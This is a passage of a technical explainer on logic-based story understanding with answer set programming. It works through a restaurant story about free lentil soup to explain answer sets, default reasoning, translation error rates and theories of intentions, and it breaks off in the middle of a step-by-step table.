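# Checking the answers of logic-based story understanding: traceable inferences, provable correctness and where both stop

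## The claim, and the logic needed to follow it

Logic-based story understanding is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program answers questions about a text by reasoning from explicit premises. The program translates the text and the question into a set of logical facts, called the logic form. It computes the answer from the logic form and a knowledge base, which contains rules about how the world works that people wrote in advance for all stories in a domain. The main alternative is statistical question answering, which includes today's large language models, where a model learns its behaviour from data.

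In a short restaurant story, Nicole goes to a vegetarian restaurant and orders lentil soup. The waitress brings it and mentions it is on the house. Nicole enjoys her soup and leaves. Did Nicole pay?

The answer is clearly no, even though the story doesn't mention a bill or payment. Without the waitress's remark, the answer would be yes, and the story still wouldn't mention payment. An unstated event is one that the text does not mention but that a reader would infer either happened or did not happen.

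Stories about familiar routines leave many events unstated. The soup story comes from *An ASP Methodology for Understanding Narratives about Stereotypical Activities* by Inclezan, Zhang and colleagues (2018). They take their explanation for these gaps from Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who wrote in 1977 that a storyteller can skip most of a routine because readers already know it. In the ordinary version of the story, where nothing is free, the text reports five events: Nicole goes to the restaurant, orders, gets her soup, eats it and leaves. Inclezan and colleagues' program reconstructs 23 physical actions from this, including the cook preparing the soup and Nicole paying the bill.

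### What the 2018 paper claims

Inclezan and colleagues test their program by asking it whether an event occurred, including events the text doesn't mention. They write that such questions are "problematic for systems based on statistical methods". Their program uses logic, so one can prove its answers correct "for certain classes of text-question pairs".

Both halves are assertions at this point. The paper contains no test of a statistical system, and for the proof it refers to methods that Todorova and Gelfond had used on a different program in 2012. It is also unclear whether "problematic" means that statistical systems get these questions wrong or that they get them right in a way nobody can check. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, from 2025, raises both concerns about language models, listing a "lack of explicit reasoning and factual reliability" among their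 limitations.

The appeal to logic also conflates two checks, tracing an answer and proving a program correct. Every conclusion of a logic-based program rests on particular rules and facts, so a reader who doubts an answer can follow the chain back to the premise they dispute. This chain, called the trace (or, in the technical literature, a justification), concerns one answer to one question. A proof of correctness covers a whole text-question class, a precisely defined family of texts and questions, including stories that nobody has written yet.

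Accuracy, the share of questions in a sample that a system answers correctly, is separate from both traceability and provable correctness. A program whose knowledge base contained the rule "everyone who eats in a restaurant pays" would wrongly answer yes for Nicole, even though its trace would correctly show how the answer followed from the rule. A correctness theorem can hold for a class of stories that includes hardly any real ones. A system could also answer 99 questions in 100 correctly without a trace or a theorem. Inclezan and colleagues report no accuracy figure. They work through four stories in detail and leave formal evaluation on a larger corpus to future work.

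For the soup story, their program returns "no" in all of its answer sets. Making sense of that result takes some logic.

### Facts, rules and two kinds of "not"

Answer set programming (ASP) is a way of writing knowledge as logical rules. Software called a solver then computes every consistent set of conclusions the rules support. The definitions here follow the tutorial *Answer Set Programming* by Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner. The restaurant rules are much simpler than those in the 2018 program.

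A fact is a bare statement, such as `ate.` for "Nicole ate". A rule has a head and a body, with a sign between them that stands for "if":

```
owes :- ate.
```

The rule `owes(nicole) :- ate(nicole).` means that Nicole owes money if she ate. The part before `:-` is the head and the part after it is the body. When everything in the body holds, the head holds too. Capital letters are variables, so `owes(X) :- ate(X).` is shorthand for one copy of the rule per individual.

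ASP has two ways of writing "not". The expression `not p` is negation as failure, and it holds when nothing supports p. The expression `-p` is explicit negation, and it holds only when the program has established that p is false. Eiter and colleagues borrow an example from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, about an agent at a railroad crossing. Here are two rules it might follow:

```
walk :- at_crossing, not train_coming.
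walk :- at_crossing, -train_coming.
```

Under the first rule, the agent walks whenever it has no information about a train, even if it has not looked. Under the second, it stays put until it has established that no train is coming.

The same difference matters for stories. Finding no payment in the text is different from knowing that no payment took place. A program that confused the two would answer "no" to "did she pay?" for almost any restaurant story, because writers rarely mention payment.

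Used together, the two negations express a default, a rule that applies unless there is evidence against it. Balduccini, Baral and Lierler (2007), in *Knowledge Representation and Question Answering*, describe a knowledge base for travel stories with a default about passports. Simplified, it comes to this:

```
needs_passport(P) :- crosses_border(P), not -needs_passport(P).
-needs_passport(P) :- eu_citizen(P), stays_in_eu(P).
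```

Under the first rule, people who cross a border need a passport unless something establishes that they don't. The second rule is an exception for EU citizens travelling between EU countries, and it blocks the first wherever it applies. Learning that a traveller is an EU citizen can therefore remove a conclusion that the program would otherwise have drawn. In classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. Readers of stories often revise their conclusions in this way, for example when they read "on the house".

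Two more rule types complete the kit. A choice rule leaves something open:

```
1 { customer_paid ; owner_paid } 1 :- settled.
```

If someone paid the bill, exactly one of these two people did, and the solver has to consider both possibilities. Inclezan and colleagues use a choice rule for misunderstood orders. When interference garbles Nicole's request for lentil soup, the waitress mistakes it for exactly one other dish, but the rule doesn't specify which.

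A constraint removes possibilities. It has a body and no head, and it discards any set of conclusions in which the whole body holds. Balduccini and colleagues have one to the effect that nobody gets a passport in under three days:

```
:- days_to_get_passport(D), D < 3.
```

### Computing an answer set by hand

An answer set is one consistent set of conclusions. For a story, it is one complete account of what happened. Negation as failure complicates the definition, because whether `not p` holds depends on what the program concludes, which in turn depends on whether `not p` holds. In 1988, Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz resolved this circularity by guessing the conclusions first and then checking the guess.

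If a program doesn't use `not`, a solver doesn't need to guess. It starts with the facts, adds the head of every rule whose body already holds, and repeats until there is nothing new to add. The result is the program's least model, the smallest set of statements that satisfies all the rules.

Now take a program P that may contain `not`, and a candidate set M. The reduct of P with respect to M, written Pᴹ, is what remains after two deletions:

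1. Delete every rule whose body contains `not a` for some statement a in M.
2. Delete all remaining `not` expressions from the other rules.

The reduct Pᴹ contains no `not`, so it has a least model. M is an answer set of P exactly when M is that least model. In other words, if we assume M only to evaluate each `not`, the rules must derive every atom in M and no others.

Here is a three-line program about an ordinary meal.

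```
ate.
pays :- ate, not free.
free :- on_the_house.
```

Try M = {ate, pays}. The statement `free` is not in M, so the first deletion removes nothing, and the second turns the middle rule into `pays :- ate.` From the fact `ate` the reduct yields `pays`. It does not yield `free`, because there is no fact `on_the_house`. The least model is {ate, pays}, the same as M, so M is an answer set. Other guesses fail:

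| Candidate M | What remains of the middle rule | Least model of the reduct | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {ate, pays} | `pays :- ate.` | {ate, pays} | yes |
| {ate} | `pays :- ate.` | {ate, pays} | no |
| {ate, free} | nothing | {ate} | no |

The guess {ate} is too small because the rules require it to include `pays`. The guess {ate, free} includes a free meal for which there is no evidence.

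Suppose the program also contains the fact `on_the_house.` and we test M = {ate, on_the_house, free}. Because `free` is in M, the first deletion removes the middle rule. The two facts and the last rule rebuild M, which is now the only answer set and does not contain `pays`. The absence of `pays` does not establish that Nicole did not pay; for that, the program needs a further rule such as `-pays :- free.` This explicit negation only requires treating `-pays` as a separate statement with a minus sign in its name and adding a constraint against having `pays` and `-pays` together. Inclezan and colleagues reach their "no" less directly: they enter the waitress's remark as a fact that the owner paid the bill, then use rules about Nicole's plans to derive the answer.

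A program can have more than one answer set. Suppose the story makes clear that someone settled the bill and leaves open who:

```
settled.
customer_paid :- settled, not owner_paid.
owner_paid :- settled, not customer_paid.
```

With M = {settled, customer_paid}, the first deletion removes the last rule, the second reduces the middle one to `customer_paid :- settled.`, and the least model equals M. By symmetry, {settled, owner_paid} passes too. The candidate with both payers fails because it deletes both rules and leaves only `settled`. The candidate with neither fails because both rules survive and produce both payers. So there are two answer sets, each a possible account of the evening, and the solver returns both. The choice rule above expresses the same thing more compactly.

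It can also happen that no candidate works:

```
paid :- not paid.
```

If M is empty, the reduct is the fact `paid`, whose least model is {paid}. If M is {paid}, the reduct is empty and so is its least model. Neither guess equals the least model of its reduct, so the rule has no answer set. Eiter and colleagues point out that any program loses all its answer sets if you add a rule like this about a statement that occurs nowhere else. A constraint amounts to such a rule with extra conditions in its body, so it rules out only the sets in which those conditions hold.

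Why go to this trouble, when one could simply ask for a set that satisfies all the rules? Because of programs like this one:

```
paid :- receipt.
receipt :- paid.
```

The set {paid, receipt} satisfies both rules, but the two statements support only each other, so there is no reason to believe either. The program has no `not`, so its reduct is the program itself. With no fact to start from, the least model is empty, so {paid, receipt} is not an answer set. Eiter and colleagues call the missing property foundedness, which means that everything in an answer set must have non-circular support. Tracing depends on foundedness because, without it, someone who asked why the bill counts as paid could go from payment to receipt and back forever.

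For a program of this basic kind with its variables written out, checking whether a given set is an answer set takes polynomial time, so anyone who distrusts the solver can recheck each answer set it returns without much effort. Deciding whether any answer set exists is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. It is harder to confirm that the solver has returned every answer set, and the conclusion "no in every answer set" depends on having all of them.

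### Actions, fluents and time

The toy programs do not represent time. In *Action Languages and Question Answering*, Lierler, Inclezan and Gelfond explain the usual way to add it, using a two-sentence story in which Ann goes to a room and Michael leaves it. Going and leaving are actions. A property that actions can change, such as Ann's being in the room, is a fluent. Numbered time steps order the events. Ann goes to the room at step 0, Michael leaves at step 1, and each action takes effect one step later.

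The knowledge base also includes conditions under which an action is impossible. For example, nobody can leave a place without being there. It follows that Michael was in the room when the story began, and that he and Ann were briefly in it together, though neither sentence of the story contains this information.

An effect rule connects an action to the fluents it changes. This one is adapted from the 2018 program, with `occurs` for actions and `holds` for fluents:

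```
-holds(on_table(Dish), T+1) :- occurs(eat(C, Dish), T).
```

If customer C eats a dish at step T, the dish is no longer on the table at step T+1. That takes care of the soup. It leaves open what happens to everything that eating does not affect, such as the menu, the waitress's position and the unpaid bill. Writing a separate rule for each unaffected fluent under each action would be hopeless, and AI researchers have known the difficulty for decades as the frame problem. In ASP a default solves it:

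```
holds(F, T+1) :- holds(F, T), not -holds(F, T+1).
```

Under the inertia rule, a fluent that holds at one step still holds at the next unless something establishes that it doesn't. Balduccini and colleagues pair it with a matching rule for false fluents, which stay false until something makes them true.

Suppose the waitress has put the soup on the table by step 5 and Nicole eats it at step 7. The inertia rule keeps the soup on the table at steps 6 and 7. For step 8, the effect rule yields the explicit negation, that the soup is not on the table, which blocks the inertia rule. The mirror-image rule then keeps the soup off the table at later steps.

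The bill is harder to handle. It starts out unpaid, and by inertia it stays unpaid until some action changes that. In the ordinary version of the story, where Nicole orders, eats and leaves, the text contains no such action. Inertia alone would therefore imply that she left without paying, but readers assume she paid. Inertia carries fluents forward but doesn't add events, so the missing payment has to come from rules about what a restaurant customer is trying to do and how she normally does it. Those rules must not add a payment when the soup is free.

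### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model contains no list of facts and rules of this kind. It is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how the system generates text: it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the network on the longer text, and repeats. Answers often follow questions in the training data, so an answer is a likely continuation of a question. Developers strengthen this tendency by instruction tuning, which is further training on hundreds of thousands of questions with answers and other instructions. Given the soup story and "Did Nicole pay?", a model that prints "No" does so because that token had a high probability after that text. The probability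 depends on the network's parameters, which are numbers adjusted by training. Current models have from under a billion to many trillions of them. Nobody wrote a rule about free soup into the parameters. If the model goes on to print "because it was on the house", it produces those words in the same way, one token at a time.

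## Translating sentences into facts

A solver takes facts and rules as input and cannot process English sentences. Inclezan and colleagues' program therefore cannot draw any conclusion about Nicole until her story has been turned into a logic form. Their pipeline does this in four stages, the first three of which they borrow from Lierler and colleagues. The story's opening sentence, "Nicole went to a vegetarian restaurant", illustrates all four.

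### From a sentence to a fact

The pipeline begins with semantic role labelling, which finds each verb and marks the part that each phrase plays in the event. A ready-made labeller called LTH produces this:

```
[A1 Nicole] [V (go.01) went] [A4 to a vegetarian restaurant]
```

The tag `go.01` stands for the first sense of "go", which is motion, not the sense in "the milk went sour". The roles come from PropBank, a collection of text that linguists have annotated with who did what in each clause. PropBank numbers the roles separately for each verb. With `go.01`, A1 is whoever moves and A4 is the end point. With `leave.01`, the verb sense in the last sentence of the story, A0 is the person leaving and A1 is the place they leave. So A1 is Nicole in the first sentence and the restaurant in the last. If a labeller picks the wrong sense of a verb, it can change the meaning of every role attached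 to that verb.

The next step is coreference resolution, in which Stanford's CoreNLP toolkit groups the phrases that refer to the same thing. In the first sentence, it has to identify little more than Nicole and the restaurant. The remark about the free soup is harder. In the original wording, the waitress brings Nicole the soup and "she told her that it was on the house". CoreNLP has to match "she" to the waitress, "her" to Nicole and "it" to the soup, and gender doesn't help with the first two because both characters are women.

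A post-processing step merges the two outputs into a discourse representation structure. This is a format from linguistics that lists the things and events in a text, gives each a label, and records what the text establishes about them:

```
entity(r1).   property(r1, nicole).
entity(r2).   property(r2, "vegetarian restaurant").
event(e1).    eventType(e1, go_01).    eventTime(e1, 0).
eventArgs(e1, a1, r1).    eventArgs(e1, a4, r2).
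```

The event gets time 0 because "went" is the first verb in the story.

These facts are still about English. They contain a verb sense, `go_01`, while the knowledge base contains an action, `go`, with preconditions and effects. A rule written by hand connects the two. In solver notation it looks like this:

```
st_hpd(go(Actor, Dest), true, S) :-
    event(E), eventType(E, go_01), eventTime(E, S),
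    eventArgs(E, a1, A), property(A, Actor),
    eventArgs(E, a4, D), property(D, Dest).
```

If the text has an event of type `go_01` at time S, with one thing in role A1 and another in role A4, then the first went to the second at step S of the story. (The rule that Inclezan and colleagues print has no condition that fixes S. Solvers reject a rule with a loose variable of that kind, so a working version needs something like the `eventTime` condition.) The result is the fact that the reasoning starts from:

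```
st_hpd(go(nicole, veg_r), true, 0).
```

The predicate `st_hpd` is short for "happened in the story", and `true` means that the event took place. The rule alone would copy the phrase "vegetarian restaurant" into the fact. Some further step, which the paper doesn't describe, replaces the phrase with the constant `veg_r`.

Somebody has to write a rule like this for every verb sense the program is meant to handle. Inclezan and colleagues think software could conceivably generate the rules from PropBank's role descriptions, but in 2018 they wrote them by hand. If a verb sense has no rule, the program leaves the event out of the logic form without giving an error message.

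### What the logic form adds to the text

Here is the ordinary version of the story next to the events in its published logic form:

| Sentence | Event recorded | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Nicole went to a vegetarian restaurant. | `go(nicole, veg_r)` | 0 |
| She ordered lentil soup. | `order(nicole, lentil_soup, waitress)` | 1 |
| The waitress set the soup in the middle of the table. | `put_down(waitress, lentil_soup, t)` | 2 |
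| Nicole enjoyed the soup. | `eat(nicole, lentil_soup)` | 3 |
| She left the restaurant. | `leave(nicole)` | 4 |

Even here the translation involves some interpretation. The second sentence doesn't mention whom Nicole gave her order to, but the fact names the waitress. "Enjoyed" is translated as `eat`, which is right for soup but would be wrong if the sentence were about enjoying the music.

The logic form also contains things that correspond to no sentence at all:

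- A cook. The fact `cook(cook1)` introduces one because the knowledge base has a part for a cook to play and the text doesn't supply anybody to play it.
- The state of the restaurant when the story begins. It is open, the customer is hungry, and the waiter is standing at the entrance.
- The step numbers, which follow the order of the verbs.

Few readers would dispute the facts about the cook or the open restaurant, and anyone who does can find the fact and delete it. The step numbers are riskier because they are correct only when the writer tells the events in the order they happened.

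Numbering events in the order they are mentioned gives the wrong sequence when a story contains a flashback. In "Nicole left the restaurant. She had ordered lentil soup", leaving gets step 0 and ordering gets step 1, although she ordered first. Inclezan and colleagues' rules reject any action by a character that isn't the next step in that character's plan, so the solver would probably find no answer set here, and someone would notice the error.

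Other flashbacks cause no such failure. For example, the story in which Ann goes to a room and Michael leaves it could instead read "Ann went to the room after Michael had left it." Lierler and colleagues number events by order of mention and, for now, disregard words such as "before" and "after", so Ann's arrival still gets step 0 and Michael's departure step 1. The program infers, as it did for the original story, that the two were briefly in the room together. This is now false, but the facts violate no rule because two people can be in the same room.

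Treating sentence order as event order is an old shortcut in this line of work. Tari and Baral, in *Using AnsProlog with Link Grammar and WordNet for QA with deep reasoning*, describe a program for travel stories that uses clock times where the text gives them. For an event without a stated time, it falls back on the order of the sentences, which they call an assumption. The method would place a flashback correctly if the text gave its time, but few stories do.

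### "On the house"

For the version with the free soup, Inclezan and colleagues keep the first two events, going and ordering. Then they record this:

```
st_hpd(pay(owner, b), true, 2).
```

The constant `b` is the bill. The waitress puts the soup on the table at step 3. Nicole eats it at step 4 and leaves at step 5.

In the story, a waitress tells a customer something, and a role labeller would return an event of telling with a speaker, a listener and a message. The story doesn't mention an owner or use a verb of paying. To produce `pay(owner, b)`, the translator has to know the idiom, assume that the waitress means what she says and has the authority to say it, and treat a charge that the restaurant waives as a payment by somebody else. Inclezan and colleagues print no rule for any of these steps. The numbering doesn't come from their pipeline either, since "brought" comes before "told"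 in the text and verb order would put the soup at step 2 and the remark at step 3. It looks as though a person read the story, understood it and wrote down the fact that the reasoning needed.

This is a fair test of the reasoning, because a program that followed the restaurant routine rigidly would still have Nicole pay the bill even when given the fact that it is paid. It is much weaker evidence that the program understands the story. If the translator had no rule for the idiom and dropped the remark, the remaining facts would be those of the ordinary story, and the program would conclude that Nicole paid. The difference between "yes" and "no" depends on one fact, and writing that fact took the only real language understanding in the example.

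The encoding also depends on Inclezan and colleagues' assumption that there is one customer, one waiter, one cook and one dish, which makes the bill and the price of the soup the same thing. They therefore translate the question "Did Nicole pay for the soup?" as whether `pay(nicole, b)` occurred. If Nicole had also ordered a glass of wine, a free soup would not have settled her bill, and `pay(owner, b)` would be false. Even in the original story, the program would answer "yes" if asked whether the owner paid the bill, whereas most people would say that nobody paid it.

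One could move the interpretation to a place where it is easier to see. The translator would record only what the waitress said, and the knowledge base would contain the idiom as a rule:

```
free(Dish) :- told(waitress, C, on_the_house(Dish)).
```

Something still has to recognise the words "on the house" in the text, but that is a much smaller job. The debatable assumption, that a dish is free because a waitress said so, becomes a premise that a sceptic can read and add exceptions to.

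### Logic forms written by hand

The follow-up paper, *An Application of ASP Theories of Intentions to Understanding Restaurant Scenarios* (Zhang, Benton and Inclezan, 2018), drops automatic translation. The researchers "ignore the natural language processing part", which they consider a difficult task on its own. They published 40 short restaurant stories, each with a logic form they had written by hand. Twelve stories come from YouTube videos for learners of English, 12 from Google Books, two from Project Gutenberg and one from an earlier paper on restaurant stories. The researchers made up the other 13.

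Before formalising the stories, the researchers turned dialogue into narration, removed sentences unrelated to the meal, and simplified some of the rest. They wanted tools like LTH and CoreNLP to process the stories later with moderate to high accuracy. Their version of the soup story has "she told Nicole" where the earlier paper has "she told her", which removes a pronoun that a coreference tool could get wrong.

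The payment by the owner is still there, at step 2, but the opening sentence now becomes `enter(nicole, veg_r)` instead of `go(nicole, veg_r)`. Going to a restaurant and entering it are different if the restaurant is closed. Two researchers worked on both papers, so even people who know the knowledge base well can translate a six-word sentence in two ways. Neither paper measures how often a translation from English is correct.

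### How often the tools are wrong

Other researchers have measured how well systems newer than LTH and CoreNLP do role labelling and coreference. They mostly report F1, which combines the share of a system's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. A perfect system scores 100%.

In *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling*, Youm, Jones and Dorr (2026) report role-labelling scores between 86.2% and 87.5% on OntoNotes, a standard test collection drawn from several genres. The best-known older system, AllenNLP, gets 86.7% on the same test. In *LLMs Can Also Do Well!*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to label roles and let it look up PropBank's descriptions of each verb. It reached 89.1% on newspaper text and 81.1% on text from a different source. Their scores exclude errors in choosing a verb's sense, so a pipeline that depends on telling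 `go.01` from other senses of "go" would make further mistakes.

Coreference tools lose more accuracy when the type of text changes. Gatti, Martinelli and Navigli (2026), in *Interpretable Coreference Resolution Evaluation Using Explicit Semantics*, gave a recent model the correct phrases and scored only how it linked them. The model, trained on OntoNotes, scored 77% on OntoNotes and 53% on LitBank, a collection of passages from English literature. Giving rare categories the same weight as people lowers these scores. On OntoNotes, links between mentions of people scored 89% and links between mentions of food scored 72%, though the test contained only 18 of those. When the model had to find the phrases itself, its score for finding them fell from 85% on OntoNotes to 48% on LitBank, partly because the two collections' annotators followed different rules about what to mark.

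None of these figures is the share of sentences that come out entirely right, which is what a logic form needs. The sentences in Youm and colleagues' test average 26 words, and Nicole's are far shorter and presumably easier. Suppose, generously, that a pipeline translates 95% of sentences without any mistake. If mistakes in different sentences are independent, the probability that a five-sentence story is wholly right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Longer stories fare worse:

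| Sentences translated correctly | 5-sentence story wholly right | 20-sentence story wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 85% | 44% | 4% |

Mistakes are probably not independent, because a tool that confuses Nicole with the waitress once may well do it again. But for short stories this makes only a limited difference. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being translated correctly, the chance of at least one mistake in five sentences is between 5% and 25% (5 × 5%), however the mistakes are related. The chance that all five are correct is therefore between 75% and 95%.

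If labelling, coreference and the hand-written rules all have to succeed, and they fail independently, each has to be right about 98.3% of the time for their combined accuracy to reach 95%.

Many mistakes are harmless because they don't affect a fact that the answer depends on. If the pipeline lost the word "vegetarian", the program would still give the right answer about the bill. But in the soup story, the answer depends on the remark that is hardest to translate.

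### Why no later step notices

The rest of the program can't catch a wrong fact because the solver never receives the text. It computes answer sets from only the logic form and the knowledge base. If a mistranslation of one story produces the same logic form as a correct translation of another, the solver returns the same answer sets for both, and every conclusion has the same trace. For example, if the translation drops the remark, Nicole's free soup becomes an ordinary paid one, and the program reasons correctly from a story in which she pays for it.

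Olson and Lierler (2019), in *Information Extraction Tool Text2ALM*, found that LTH consistently misread sentences like "Fred handed the football to Bill" as if Fred had handed away Bill's football, and their program correctly answered only 22% of the questions in the task containing such sentences.

The knowledge base catches translation errors that contradict it. If a translation has someone leave a room they were never in, the program has no answer set. But a missing answer set doesn't prove that the translation was wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a story in which two customers order different soups. One version of their program finds no answer set for it even when the facts are right, because its theory of intentions allows a waiter only one main goal at a time.

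Some translation errors go unnoticed even when they produce a contradiction, because the program is built to explain surprises. When Nicole orders lentil soup and the waitress brings miso, Inclezan and colleagues' program infers that interference garbled either the order or the waitress's request to the cook. If the waitress brought the right soup but the translator wrote `miso_soup` by mistake, the program would receive the same facts and infer the same misunderstanding, although the only error was the translator's.

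To catch errors like these, someone has to compare the facts with the text. A person can do that in a minute or two for a five-sentence story. Running a second labeller and looking at the disagreements takes less effort, but it can miss most of the errors. By Youm and colleagues' figures, their labeller and AllenNLP gave the same wrong label to about 11% of all words and punctuation marks in the test. Comparing the two outputs would have flagged none of these shared errors, which made up around four-fifths of AllenNLP's total. The two systems have similar designs and learned from the same kind of data, so a less similar translator, such as a large language model, might make a better check. Another option is to accept only texts in a controlled language, a restricted form of English that is easier to translate correctly.

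## Rules that supply the events a story leaves out

A correct translation of the ordinary soup story gives the solver five events, none of which is a payment. The knowledge base has to add the payment, but must not add one when the soup is free.

### Mueller's script

The simplest way to fill in a story about a restaurant visit is to write down the usual course of events and assume that every visit followed it. Schank and Abelson call this fixed sequence a script. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) includes one. In its last scene, the waitress brings the bill, and the customer tips her, pays the cashier and leaves. When readers of a brief text can answer questions like "Did John eat?", Bower, Black and Turner take this as a sign that the text has called up the whole script.

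Erik Mueller's *Modelling Space and Time in Narratives about Restaurants* (2007) describes a program he built on this idea. The program extracts key information from a text into a template, turns the template into a reasoning problem, uses a commonsense knowledge base to build a model of the meal, and answers questions by consulting the model. Mueller ran it on web texts and American literature, and Inclezan and colleagues write that it performed well.

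The program uses the script in the second stage. According to Inclezan and colleagues, it finds the last action in the script that the text mentions, then records that action and all the actions before it in the script as facts. In the ordinary soup story, that action is Nicole's leaving. Paying comes before leaving in the script, so the program correctly records "Nicole paid" as a fact.

In the story with the free soup, the last action is again Nicole leaving, so the program again records that she paid. If the story had stopped at "Nicole enjoyed the soup", the program would not have made this mistake, but only because paying comes after eating in the script.

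Telling the program that the owner paid wouldn't help. A default has a condition that an exception can block, like the passport rule for EU citizens, but a bare fact has no condition to block. The program would have two payments for one bill or, if its rules forbid paying a bill twice, no consistent account.

A designer could write a second script for free meals, but a story in which the customer gets a free meal because the waiter brought the wrong dish would need a third. If ten departures from the routine can each occur independently, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the designer has to foresee them all.

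Mueller's program is therefore suited only to ordinary meals. Inclezan and colleagues report that it did not process exceptional stories correctly. Mueller's texts are proprietary, so they couldn't run their own program on them, and there is no evidence that it would score higher on the same questions.

### What an action needs and what it changes

Inclezan and colleagues replace the fixed sequence with a program that derives events from the effects of actions, what each character wants, and rules about when a character carries on or gives up.

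The rules about effects and impossible actions are of the kinds already shown. The one that limits eating is:

```
impossible(eat(C, Dish), T) :- customer(C), -holds(on_table(Dish), T).
```

A customer can't eat a dish that isn't on the table. If Nicole ate the soup, somebody must have put it on the table first, and to do that the waitress must have fetched it from the kitchen. Preconditions like these determine much of the order of events that a script just lists.

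Other rules define one fluent in terms of others. For example, a customer is "satiated and out" when she is satiated and her location is outside the restaurant. Such fluents are useful as goals.

### Activities

An activity is a plan and the goal it serves. Inclezan and colleagues give each role in the restaurant one main activity, and the customer's main activity contains two smaller ones.

| Activity | Plan | Goal |
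|---|---|---|
| Customer, main | go to the restaurant; follow the waiter to the table; sit; *order* (below); eat; *settle the bill* (below); stand up; walk to the entrance; leave | satiated and out |
| Customer, *order* | pick up the menu; put it down; order | order transmitted |
| Customer, *settle the bill* | ask for the bill; pay | done with payment |
| Waiter | greet the customer; lead her to the table; walk to the kitchen; request the food; pick up the food; walk to the table; put the food down; walk to the counter; pick up the bill; walk to the table; put the bill down | customer served and billed |
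| Cook | prepare the food | done with the request |

The customer's plan still includes paying, at the same point as in the script, but paying now belongs to a sub-activity whose goal is to have the payment made. Somebody else can achieve that goal for her.

### The theory of intentions

To derive events from a table of plans, Inclezan and colleagues use a theory of intentions, a set of axioms about how an agent takes up a goal, works through a plan and stops. *An Architecture for Intentional Agents* (Blount, 2013) developed the theory for software that controls its own behaviour. *A Theory of Intentions for Intelligent Agents* (Blount, Gelfond and Balduccini, 2015) presents a version with 40 axioms.

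Blount's example is an agent called Bob, who has to meet his colleague John. Four rooms lie in a row, with Bob in the first and John in the third. Bob plans to walk to the third room. If John walks towards him and they meet in the second room, Bob should stop there. If John moves to the fourth room, Bob's plan can no longer work, so he should drop it and make another.

To get this behaviour, the theory adds mental fluents to the physical ones. Two of them do most of the work:

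- `active_goal(G)` holds while the agent intends to achieve G.
- `status(M, K)` records progress in activity M. K is the number of the last component that the agent has completed. It is 0 when the agent has just started, and −1 when the activity is not under way.

Mental actions change these fluents. Selecting a goal makes it active, starting an activity sets its status to 0, and stopping it sets the status back to −1. Physical actions can change them too. When Nicole goes to the restaurant, her location changes and the status of her main activity rises from 0 to 1, so the next action is the second one in the plan.

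Mental fluents obey inertia, as the soup's position does, so an intention persists until something ends it. This lets the program infer from "Nicole ordered" that she still intends to eat and pay, without further information.

### Carrying on, stopping and replanning

At each step, the program has to determine what every character does next. Simplified, the rules for main activities are:

```
occurs(A, T) :- in_progress(P, M, T), next_action(P, M, A, T),
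                not futile(P, M, T), not impossible(A, T).
occurs(stop(P, M), T) :- active(P, M, T), goal(M, G),
                         -active_goal(P, G, T).
occurs(stop(P, M), T) :- in_progress(P, M, T), futile(P, M, T).
occurs(replan(P, G), T) :- active_goal(P, G, T),
                           -in_progress(P, G, T), not replanned(P, G, T).
```

Under the first rule, a person performs the next action in their current activity, unless the activity has become futile or the action is impossible at the moment. If the action is impossible, the person waits, which is why Nicole sits at her table while the cook makes the soup. The second rule stops an activity whose goal is no longer active, usually because somebody has achieved it. The third stops an activity that can no longer succeed. The fourth applies to a person who still has a goal but no activity under way to reach it.

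The last rule is a constraint that discards any account in which a character performs a physical action that isn't the next step in one of that character's activities. The owner is exempt because the program treats the owner's payment as an event that isn't part of anyone's plans.

Blount wrote the theory for an agent that knows its own mind, and he proves that the agent's mental state is the same in every past it considers possible. A reader of a story is in a weaker position, because the text may leave open what the waitress thinks she is doing. Inclezan and colleagues therefore give each mental fluent an extra slot for the person it belongs to, and let the solver choose among activities:

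```
1 { occurs(start(P, M), T+1) : actor(M, P), goal(M, G) } 1 :-
    occurs(select(P, G), T).
```

One step after selecting a goal, a person starts exactly one of the activities that could achieve it. The solver tries every candidate activity and discards those that conflict with the rest of the story.

They also change what counts as futile. Bob simulates his plan and carries on as long as it would succeed in at least one of the situations he may be in. The reader's program uses a list of conditions written in advance. For example, the customer's activity is futile if she wants to enter and the restaurant is closed, or if the dish she wants is unavailable. The list is easy to inspect, but if the kitchen catches fire and the list doesn't cover fires, the program will conclude that the customer keeps waiting for her soup.

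Replanning is also weaker in the reader's program. Bob would look for the new plan with the fewest physical actions, but the program infers only that the character needs another plan, not which one.

### Fitting five events into thirty-three steps

The text numbers its events from 0 to 4, and the inferred events have to fit around them. The program keeps two time lines, one for the story and a longer one for the reasoning. The main rule that connects them is a choice rule:

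```
1 { map(S, T) : step(T) } 1 :- story_step(S).
```

Each story step S corresponds to exactly one reasoning step T. A second rule keeps the events in order, so a later story step always corresponds to a later reasoning step. A constraint requires something to happen at every reasoning step up to the last event in the text. The translator can also add a fact that two story steps are consecutive on the longer timeline of reasoning steps.

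The account of the ordinary soup story takes 33 reasoning steps, numbered 0 to 32. There are 237,336 ways to choose five of them for the events in the text, and the published account uses steps 2, 11, 19, 20 and 31. The activity rules narrow the choice. Nicole can't order until the waitress has seated her and she has looked at the menu, which takes until step 10. Characters act as soon as they can, so she orders at step 11.

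Michael (2013), in *Story Understanding... Calculemus!*, treats the same problem in general and points out that each way of placing a story on a longer time line can give a different reading of it. He proves that a program can always find out in finite time whether a story can fit a reader's knowledge, because only placements up to a certain length matter. The bound, counted from the last dated event the reader knows of, is (2ᶠ + 2) × c, where f is the number of fluents and c is the size of the formal version of the story. For 20 fluents and five facts, that is more than five million steps.

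In practice, somebody picks a much shorter time line, so a program may find no answer set because the time line was too short for the story.

### The ordinary soup story

This is the account that Inclezan and colleagues' program produces. Events from the text are in bold.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Nicole selects the goal of being satiated and out, and starts her activity |
| 2 | **Nicole goes to the restaurant** |
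| 3–4 | The waitress selects her goal and starts her activity |
| 5–7 | The waitress greets Nicole and leads her to the table; Nicole sits |
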